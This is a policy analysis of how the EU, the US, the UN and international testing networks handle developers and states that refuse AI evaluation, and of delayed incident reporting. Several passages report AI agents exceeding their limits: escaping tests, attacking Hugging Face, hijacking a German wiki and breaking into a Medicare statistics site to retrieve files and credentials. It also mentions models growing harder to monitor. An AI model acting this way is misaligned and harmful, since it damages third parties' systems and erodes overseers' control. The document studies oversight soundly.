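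Before using any of these powers, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to fix a systemic risk during these talks, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This lets a reluctant developer settle without admitting that it was wrong.

Articles 91 to 93 don't let officials search a company's offices or question its staff. However, the Commission has such powers over AI systems (finished products, as opposed to the models inside them) that a company builds on its own model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. An inspection of a developer's chatbot could therefore produce evidence that the developer had kept out of its written answers about the model.

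The biggest gap in the Commission's powers is over unreleased models. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the Commission won't apply the rules while a model is being tested, but will if the model escapes and affects the EU market, as he said happened with the attack on Hugging Face. Even if the courts accept this, a developer could still withhold an unreleased model that hasn't escaped and affected the EU market, and the Commission would have no clear right to the kind of test that UK AISI does before a release.

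The Commission also has to wait until August 2027 to enforce the rules for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The delay covers Meta's Llama 4, for example, which came out in April 2025, but not the models that have replaced it.

### Fines and the chance of paying one

The European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to carry out a measure the Commission has asked for. The Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap applies when turnover exceeds €500 million. For smaller companies, the €15 million cap can be a much larger share of turnover.

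The Commission could fine a hypothetical developer with a turnover of €40 billion at most 3 per cent of that, or €1.2 billion. Suppose refusing an evaluation is worth €200 million to the developer because it avoids a delay and some embarrassing results. If the developer cares only about money, it compares this gain with the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

| Chance of a fine | Expected cost if the fine is €1.2 billion | Expected cost if the fine is €300 million |
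|---|---|---|
| 5% | €60 million | €15 million |
| 20% | €240 million | €60 million |
| 50% | €600 million | €150 million |
| 80% | €960 million | €240 million |

With the maximum fine, refusing is no longer profitable once the chance of punishment exceeds one in six. With a fine of €300 million, the chance must exceed two in three. A developer that expects a long court case would discount the fine further, because it would pay years later, if at all. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the Act.

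The Commission's fines for large companies can fall far below the legal maximum. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that allows fines of up to 10% of turnover. The fine was about 0.25% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, or about one-fortieth of the maximum. One-fortieth of €1.2 billion is €30 million, which wouldn't deter the invented developer even if it were certain to pay. But fines under another law for different conduct are only a rough guide, and refusing outright to let officials examine a dangerous model might well lead to a much larger fine.

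A developer may be able to pay one fine and keep refusing. Article 101 lets the Commission impose fines, but it mentions periodic penalty payments, which usually grow for as long as a violation lasts, only in a passage about setting the amount. The Commission could presumably make a new request and fine a second refusal, but each round would take time.

The chance of enforcement depends partly on how many staff the AI Office has. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* (Financial Express) reports that the EU had added 38 people to the AI Office as a whole. With that many people, the office may be able to investigate a few leading developers, but hardly all of them at once.

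Politics matters at least as much. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump responded to the Google fine by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatening it with serious consequences. A developer that expects him to retaliate may believe the Commission will never fine it, however clear the violation. The Commission could weaken that belief by fining a developer early for an obvious refusal, even modestly.

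### Keeping a model off the market

The Commission's strongest response is to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Suppose the invented developer earns a fifth of its turnover, or €8 billion a year, in the EU. Three months off the market would cost it about €2 billion in sales. Its lost profit would be smaller, but it might also lose customers for good. Even a small chance of these losses could worry the company more than a fine.

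Yet the power to have a model withdrawn also depends partly on fines. Under Article 93 the Commission can ask the developer to withdraw the model, and under Article 101 it can fine a developer that doesn't. Neither article lets officials switch the model off themselves. A recall would also do little about copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

A developer may also doubt that the Commission would have a popular model withdrawn, because that would disrupt European businesses and public services that had done nothing wrong. The threat is more believable if the model is new and has few customers, or if the Commission would restrict only the model's most dangerous abilities.

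The American export control directive to Anthropic in June 2026 showed how fast a market restriction can work. But it came from the company's home government and was unrelated to a refusal to be tested. Anthropic would have found it much harder to defy the US government than to leave the European market.

### What the EU has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents AI developers before the EU and 29 August was a Saturday.

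Some of the requests covered safety, security, monitoring and independent outside evaluation. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission also sent compulsory requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in voluntary, informal talks with the AI Office.

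The August requests were headed "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company into thinking it can ignore them. They concerned AI models, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with such requests. For AI systems, according to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request but may not answer it falsely.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their models had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations, how these incidents had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that by 24 November the Commission had sent each company two requests and received their answers.

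In early December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was studying the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission had not announced a fine or corrective order against either company by then.

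This tells us little about how the EU would handle a developer that ignored a request or refused to open a model to evaluators, because OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code and answered the questions. The investigation is about whether they controlled their models properly. Signing didn't protect them from it, and there is no public sign that Meta has suffered for not signing, though it may have been among the unnamed recipients in August.

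Campaigners want the Commission to move faster. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group that helped organise an appeal to the Commission in July, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". In November, other groups urged EU leaders to use every available power, including fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the Act's strictest duties depend largely on what developers say about themselves, Uuk reports. The Commission is trying to reduce that dependence by building its own secure facilities for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

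Still, four months isn't long for a regulator that has to give companies time to answer and defend themselves. If the Commission fined a company for the wrong violation or without a proper hearing, it could lose in court, and other developers would be more willing to refuse. The delay will be harder to excuse if a developer refuses outright and the Commission only sends it more questions.

### American laws and pledges

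The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. Instead, states, the president and AI companies have produced a mix of duties and pledges, and the consequences for a developer that does not take part vary greatly depending on which applies.

| Arrangement | What it involves | What happens to a developer that declines |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's audit law, SB 315 | From January 2028, independent audits and published summaries | It breaks the law if its annual revenue is above $500 million |
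| California's auditor registry | A public list of auditors | Nothing, unless another rule requires it to hire one |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nothing formal |
| Proposed industry standards body | Common standards, if the companies agree on them | Nothing so far |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Outside staff working inside the company | Criticism at most |

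Only the Illinois law makes refusal illegal. It is narrower than the EU's access powers, however, because the developer commissions the audit and the auditor checks whether the developer meets its obligations. The law doesn't entitle a state official to test the next model. A developer can also choose an auditor that is likely to be lenient, although it has to publish a summary of the result.

A registry of auditors, like California's, can make that sort of choice easier to spot. If an independent authority sets the conditions for joining the registry and can remove careless auditors, a developer that picks an auditor outside it has to explain why. A registry would therefore be much more useful combined with a duty like the one in Illinois than alone.

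The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 has the most prominent supporters but no means of enforcement. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and executives from the software company Palantir attended the White House event but didn't sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord created no new regulatory requirements. But its text allows for its measures to become law later, so companies that stayed out may have to follow standards that others wrote.

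Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly proposed the accord to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). So Meta rejected the EU's code but helped write an accord that calls for an outside auditor. The obvious difference is that the code is backed by a regulator, though the accord is also only one page long and doesn't cover copyright. Microsoft and Amazon signed the code but not the White House accord. Microsoft also has testing agreements with both CAISI and UK AISI, so its decision not to sign the accord is poor evidence that it objects to outside scrutiny.

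Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry standards body. If only those three founded it, it would have little power over non-members such as Meta and xAI. Finance offers a stronger model. American brokerage firms that deal with the public are generally required by law to belong to FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for them under government supervision. A firm that FINRA expels can lose its business. Without a similar law, a developer could refuse to join an AI standards body with little consequence and still benefit from its members' testing. Government supervision would also help stop the leading companies from writing standards that suit only themselves.

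Embedded-evaluator pledges are the least secure of these arrangements, because the company that makes one also decides what it means. OpenAI faced criticism but no penalty when its November agreements fell short of its September promise, and a developer that never made such a pledge did not face that criticism.

### Whether compulsion drives products away

Developers often warn that they will keep their products out of a market if its regulator demands too much, and sometimes they do. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Europeans would go without useful tools, and European companies would compete against foreign rivals that had them. The regulator might lose too, since it has much less power over a model that nobody sells in its market.

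Meta's decision is weaker evidence against compulsory testing than it looks, because the dispute was mainly about using Europeans' personal data to train models, which a developer can't easily undo after training. Testing a finished model costs much less. It would make no sense for the invented developer to give up €8 billion a year in European sales to avoid a €200 million burden, and any customers it abandoned would probably go to a rival that had accepted the test.

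But developers decide model by model. Suppose the same company has a specialised hacking model that would earn only €50 million a year in the EU. If an evaluation would cost €20 million in staff time and delay, and the company puts the risk of leaked secrets at €40 million, it does better to keep the model out of the EU. The threat to withhold products is therefore most believable for powerful models with few customers, which are also the ones regulators most want to examine.

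If a developer would rather give up European sales than let anyone check whether its model is safe, European customers may be better off without the model. Virkkunen has said that a company which calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The case for going without the model is much less convincing if the developer is afraid of losing its weights and the regulator has refused a safer way of testing.

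Keeping a model out of Europe also doesn't protect Europeans from it. Someone elsewhere can use it to attack a European hospital, or the model may escape from a test and attack one on its own. European defenders would have no early access to the model to help them find and fix the flaws it could exploit. The EU was in roughly this position with Mythos 5.1, though probably because of American restrictions rather than the AI Act.

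Regulators can make withholding less attractive by lowering the cost of being tested. They could leave the weights on the developer's computers, accept an equivalent test by another institute, and promise to finish by a fixed date. In the example of the hacking model, halving both the cost of the evaluation and the risk of a leak would cut the total to €30 million, and the developer would gain by selling the model in Europe.

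## What international bodies have done when a state refuses

No international body can fine a state for staying out of AI testing, though the European Commission can fine a company that shuts out its evaluators. Governments that want to go ahead can outvote the objecting state, weaken the text until that state signs, narrow the body's task to something the state accepts, or continue in a smaller group.

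| Response | Main example | What the others kept | What they gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outvoting | The UN's scientific panel on AI | The body and its agreed mandate | The objector's support |
| Weakening the text | The New Delhi summit declaration | Almost everyone's signature | Commitments that anyone could check |
| Narrowing the task | The Network's turn to measurement | All ten members | Shared guidance on what results mean for safety |
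| A smaller group | The 2023 testing statement and the Network | Easier agreement among allies | China's participation |

These responses often overlap, and a body can also change for reasons unrelated to any refusal.

### The UN's scientific panel

UN members agreed in September 2024 to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. They negotiated the details for several months, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, adopted the terms without a vote on 26 August 2025.

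The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) creates a panel of 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Their annual summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and exclude military uses. The resolution also created a Global Dialogue, an annual meeting of up to two days where governments and others discuss AI governance.

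Under an earlier United Nations outline (2025), the panel would also have assessed AI's capabilities. The final mandate doesn't mention them, so governments may already have weakened the text to reach agreement, though it isn't clear who wanted the change.

The United States could have asked for a vote on the AI resolution in August. That same morning, it asked for one on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Letting the AI resolution pass doesn't amount to supporting it, but it weakens the later American claim that the panel went beyond the UN's powers.

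### The vote of February 2026

The Assembly still had to appoint the 40 experts whom Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended. On 12 February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote, and the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 members didn't vote.

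The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the American representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. She also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the panel's selection had not been transparent.

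Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries and China, replied that those countries needed a fair role in shaping AI governance, and regretted that anyone had called a vote. Spain argued that AI makes states interdependent in ways no state can govern alone. Britain voted for the panel but urged its members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements.

The panel's mandate gives little support to the overreach argument, because the panel can't regulate, inspect or order anything. The UN Charter lets the General Assembly start studies to promote international cooperation on economic and social matters, which describes the panel's work fairly well. The United States has a slightly better case against the Dialogue, because the resolution asks the co-chairs of its second meeting to seek "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI. Those understandings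 would not be rules, though they could be a first step towards them.

The complaint about selection is more specific, and the UN could do something about it. Guterres said three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, but outsiders can't tell from that why these 40 were chosen. Supporters cared about this too. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 (2026), said the bloc had always wanted a transparent, merit-based process. Publishing the assessments, or at least the scoring method, would have answered the complaint much better than a vote on the whole list.

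Ukraine had a narrower objection. It supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian expert, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. When a state gives a reason this specific, the other members know what they would have to change.

The United States voted no, but its vote counts as abstention on the scale used here because the country exercised an ordinary right and stopped nothing. Two American professors also sit on the panel.

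### Why a majority couldn't get hold of a model

The General Assembly can create bodies and appoint their members by majority vote, but it can only make recommendations on most matters outside the UN's own affairs. If 117 states voted to ask the United States for access to an unreleased model, the United States could lawfully decline. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States has a formal veto there. Even if the American government agreed to give access, it would need the developer's consent or a law that made consent unnecessary.

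The panel avoids this problem by working with existing research, so no single state can stop it by withholding a model. But it can only summarise what others have made available. If CAISI's assessments stay secret and developers publish less, the panel's reports will become less informative even if no one refuses the panel anything.

The panel's funding is also insecure. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources and encourages voluntary contributions. The United States, whose assessed share of the UN's regular budget is 22%, could probably harm the panel more by withholding funds than it did by voting. The General Assembly may also decide whether to continue the arrangement during a review in its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027.

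Support for the panel is less solid than the February vote suggests. In November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution about the panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. The EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported 47 abstentions, while TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported 42. The full Assembly was due to vote on the draft in December.

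Some opponents of the draft, including Norway and Switzerland, had welcomed the panel in February. The EU argued that the Russian text departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence the review of UN digital policy before substantive talks had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Russia's deputy ambassador accused Western governments of using tricks to delay important decisions. But the EU's complaint was specific enough to deserve an answer, and India, which voted for the draft, had itself insisted in June that the panel keep to its agreed mandate (Parvathaneni (2026), in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*).

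### Unsigned statements and weaker ones

Governments at a summit can sign a statement without a vote, so an objector can't stop the others from signing. At the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025, about 60 countries, including France, India and China, signed a statement calling for AI that is open, inclusive, safe and sustainable, while the United States and Britain refused.

Britain said it agreed with much of the text but thought the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address national security. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. The American government gave no comparable explanation of its refusal. The closest was a speech by Vice-President JD Vance, who told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and warned against working with authoritarian governments.

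If these were the real reasons, the hosts couldn't easily have won over both countries. Britain wanted more in the text about governance and security, whereas Vance's speech suggests the United States wanted less international governance. Both refusals count as abstention on the scale used here, because the statement gave no institute access to a model and refusing to sign it stopped no tests. British officials could have made their reason more useful by publishing the wording they wanted.

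The United States did sign the declaration at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries signed, including Britain and China. The declaration relied on voluntary initiatives and dealt largely with wider access to AI and its economic benefits. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said during the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States therefore probably signed because the declaration contained little it needed to refuse, not because American policy had changed.

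The hosts gained the American signature that the Paris statement lacked, which may help keep the United States in later talks. But the declaration contained no promise about testing, so nobody could use it to show that a government had broken one. It is also hard to attribute the change in American behaviour since Paris to the wording alone, because the Paris statement was weak too.

The United States also declined to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report, according to TIME. Governments commissioned the report, a review of research on AI risks, after the Bletchley summit. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, now also co-chairs the UN panel. The United States had backed the previous edition and commented on drafts of the new one. It is unclear whether the United States disliked the report's contents or wanted to withdraw from international commitments more generally.

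The report was still published, on 3 February 2026, with the backing of about 30 countries and international organisations, including Britain, China and the EU. Independent experts wrote it, so governments did not have to approve every sentence. The report lost some political weight because the United States refused to back it, but it would have been a less useful account of the risks if the writers had removed findings until the United States agreed.

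### The Network without "safety" in its name

The day after voting against the UN panel, the United States promoted its work in a different international body. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI founded the Network and will keep advocating American interests there. This fits with the American representative's support at the UN for cooperation among "like-minded nations". The United States was willing to discuss evaluation with other governments, at least in a small group whose work suited it.

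That work had changed since the Network's launch. In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) said its members aimed to advance AI safety and help governments understand the risks of advanced systems. They planned to share research, possibly run joint tests and exchange results, develop common ways to interpret tests, and include countries at every level of development. The text did not oblige any member to provide a model, and most of the plans were qualified by "as appropriate".

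In December 2025 the Network's members dropped "safety" from its name. The UK government attributed the change to the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. By February 2026 the Network was describing its work, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, as strengthening the science of evaluation.

The Trump administration may have influenced the change without forcing it. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting that confirmed the new name, and had dropped "safety" from its own name six months earlier. NIST says that the consensus reached there reflected much of CAISI's work, and that CAISI takes part in the Network partly to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* lists continued membership among the American government's AI safety measures,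 which suggests that the Fund didn't take that membership for granted. If the other members feared that the United States would leave, they had a reason to choose a name and task that it liked.

But Britain had renamed its own institute in February 2025, before the Americans renamed theirs, as BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* points out. MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* also presents the Network's change as part of a wider trend. Britain became the Network's coordinator at the same meeting, so it does not seem to have been a reluctant participant. Neither the British nor the American announcement mentions a demand or a threat to leave. The United States probably influenced the change, since it hosted the meeting and supplied much of the technical material, but there is no public evidence that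 it pressed the others into it.

### What the narrower task produced

The February consensus included some useful but fairly general advice. Evaluators should know why they are running a test, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and consider how safeguards work in different languages. Members left open whether evaluators should use "risk models", which explain how the thing a test measures could lead to real harm. They also couldn't agree on how flexible a common report template should be.

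The Network's first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), is more practical. It deals mainly with automatically marked tests of what a model can do. For example, evaluators often reword a test's instructions to get a model's best performance. If they test the wording on the same questions they use for the final score, they may find instructions that happen to suit those questions and overestimate the model's ability.

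The document therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 5 to explore how the model behaves, 150 to improve the instructions, and the remaining 45 only for the final score. Evaluators should also record whether the model's safeguards were on, keep full logs, and look for cheating, such as a model searching for answers online. If a model's output mentions that this may be a test, the evaluator should report that with the results.

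Such rules could make it easier for institutes to accept one another's results. A state can also follow them without showing anyone a secret model, so it has little reason to refuse.

However, the document leaves out several kinds of test that matter greatly for safety: attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't, and tests of how likely it is to behave in a certain way. It also leaves out tests of AI agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks on their own, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month the document came out. The Network plans to give agents particular attention next, according to AISI.

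The document also does not cover how to interpret results, although in 2024 the members had listed common approaches to interpretation among their aims. Two institutes could follow the guidance exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model was safe to release.

This is only partly a loss. The original plans were voluntary, and agreeing on basic methods first is a sensible way for ten governments to start. Members can still run the omitted tests at home, as UK AISI does. The main effect of the new focus is that the Network now offers less help to a government that wants a shared judgment about danger. No member is publicly known to have refused the broader task, so there is no refusal here to classify.

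### China: refused or not invited?

China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about AI risks, on 1 November 2023, but it wasn't among the governments in the next day's statement on safety testing. Prime Minister Sunak called those governments like-minded, which suggests that the hosts had chosen them. China had come to the summit and signed what it was asked to sign, so its absence from the second statement looks much more like exclusion than refusal.

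The Network began in a similar way. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched it at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). CSIS considered Germany and Italy potential members because they had signed a statement of intent at Seoul. China hadn't signed it, but neither had Kenya, which became a founding member, so the existing group could evidently admit a non-signatory if it wanted to.

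In November 2024 China had no single national counterpart to the other institutes. It presented one, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the association to Chinese researchers and policy experts with international connections, who wanted a body that could take part in global discussions. The association is some evidence that China wanted contact with foreign institutes, and it removed one practical obstacle to membership.

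There is no public record of an invitation to China or of a Chinese refusal. An invitation seems unlikely while the United States uses the Network to "counter authoritarian influence". On this evidence, it would be wrong to call China a holdout. Anyone who wanted China to join would first have to persuade the current members.

That doesn't prove China would accept. In July 2026 it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). China may now prefer a body it leads. The Russian technology site CNews reports that at the UN Security Council in September, China called for limits on AI and close cooperation, while the United States opposed global governance. But a speech supporting cooperation commits China to very little. China's position would be clearer if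 the Network offered it membership on stated terms, or if China offered foreign testers access to an unreleased Chinese model.

The small group has probably found it easier to agree on methods and share sensitive findings, but in exchange it knows less about Chinese models before their release. This matters less for open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 than for models that Chinese companies keep private. If the Network and the Chinese organisation develop different testing methods, each may also find it harder to trust the other's results.

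### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have since started to talk about AI directly. Their negotiators discussed it during trade consultations before the September 2026 summit in Washington, and China called the exchanges candid and constructive (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). At the summit, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The dialogue is meant to cover both risks and benefits, and the two governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

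On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss keeping humans in control of the technology. He said Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue the following week in Shenzhen, around a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders on 18–19 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

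The dialogue brings together the two countries with the most important developers, which neither the Network nor the UN panel can do in the same way. The United States can also accept the dialogue much more easily than a UN process, where a majority could outvote it. But either government can end the talks by leaving, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt work on safety. Other countries have no seat, even though an AI incident could harm them just as badly.

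Exchanging testing practices is also very different from testing each other's models. American officials could explain how they test for hacking skills without giving a Chinese evaluator access to an American system. That is probably a sensible start between rivals, since the technical protections needed for joint tests aren't ready. But an agreement to discuss methods doesn't show that either side has agreed to verification.

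### Britain and the G20

Britain wants broader, global principles and standards, which Prime Minister Burnham called for in September. It is due to hold the G20 presidency in 2027, which would let it put AI testing on the agenda of a group of major economies that includes both the United States and China.

The United States hosts the G20 before that, in Miami in December 2026, and when Bessent gave his speech, Trump and Xi were expected to meet there again. As host, the United States has a large say over what leaders discuss. Because Trump is hostile to worldwide regulation, Britain has little reason to expect much support there for Burnham's proposal.

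Britain would have more control over the G20's agenda in 2027 but not over the outcome, because the G20 normally works by consensus and one determined member can keep a commitment out of the final text. The G20 also has no testing staff of its own. A modest British proposal, such as common security standards for evaluators or a promise to give reasons for refusing a test, would have a better chance than a demand for access to models.

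The United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 and objected to the summit issuing a declaration in its absence, but the leaders who attended issued one anyway. Britain could try the same with a statement on AI testing. The signatories would then have common principles, but most of the models they wanted to test would still belong to companies in the United States, which would not have signed.

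## When incident reports are withheld or delayed

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the break-in "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. An institute that is refused a model knows about the refusal, but until that email Services Australia didn't know there was anything to ask about.

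This also distorts comparisons between companies, because a developer that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems, "and we have looked". His statement is more informative than saying nothing, but outsiders can't easily tell how thoroughly Anthropic searched.

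### Four explanations for a missing report

A developer that hasn't reported an incident may not know about it, may still be investigating, may know enough to report but be putting it off, or may be hiding it. These cases look identical from outside, but someone with access to the developer's records can usually tell them apart.

| What the developer is doing | Records that would show it |
|---|---|
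| It doesn't know | Monitoring logs with no alert, and the date when someone first recognised the incident |
| It is investigating | Dated tests and queries, and a list of open questions that gets shorter |
| It is delaying | A nearly finished account that waits for approval while no new facts arrive |
| It is concealing | A decision not to tell someone entitled to know, deleted records, or a false answer to a direct question |

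A developer that barely monitors its agents can truthfully say it didn't know about an incident. That doesn't always excuse its failure to report, so one also has to ask what monitoring it had. The date it first recognized the incident matters most, because legal deadlines usually run from about then. A developer could gain weeks by counting an incident as "discovered" only when its investigation ends.

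A case from the spring of 2026 shows that judging why a company withheld an incident can depend on internal records outsiders don't have. According to Reuters' reporting in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki, and company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already made public. An internal note from the time giving that reason would support the company, while a message about avoiding more bad headlines would support its critics.

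### The Medicare case by date

The agent ran on an internal model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI had asked it to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the agent had trouble finding the answer, it got into the non-public part of the site, retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records.

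In November, the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's account of them, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the site | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 55 |
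| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the site offline | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 93 |
| 6 October | Kwon apologises at the hearing | 110 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* uses the same count. It was already 19 June in Australia when the agent got in, so by Australian dates the notice came 83 days later.

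OpenAI probably didn't know about the break-in during the first 55 days. It found the incident while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, a search it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. But OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and urgently alerted staff, which suggests its monitoring in June wasn't good enough.

The next 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Nothing public shows when the company knew enough to send a useful warning, so outsiders can't say exactly when investigation turned into delay. Kwon conceded at the hearing that it is "better to inform even with partial information". There is little sign that OpenAI tried to conceal anything from Services Australia, since it volunteered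 something the agency might never have found.

The email also went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff took another four days to confirm the weakness, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. On 18 September the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. So the government was responsible for part of the delay in informing the public after 10 September.

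Services Australia has also been slow to report incidents. Between 2018–19 and 2024–25 it notified the privacy regulator of 165 data breaches, 117 of them 50 days or more after becoming aware of the incident, according to a federal audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. These delays suggest that a government demanding prompt reports should check whether its own agencies can send and receive them, though the breaches involved different facts and rules and don't excuse OpenAI.

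OpenAI also had to change a claim in its first notice. On 10 September its security team wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this eight days later. But on 28 September OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. It may have learned more in between. Early reports will sometimes be wrong, so a developer that sends one also has to send corrections to everyone who relied on it.

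On the scale used here, the late notice was non-cooperation. A developer normally owes outsiders only what it has promised, but that principle applies to the developer's own model, and here OpenAI's agent had entered someone else's server. OpenAI was at fault for that interference, and made it worse by leaving the server's owner unaware of an open weakness for four weeks. The known damage was limited. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that it should have handled its response better.

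### Which legal deadlines applied

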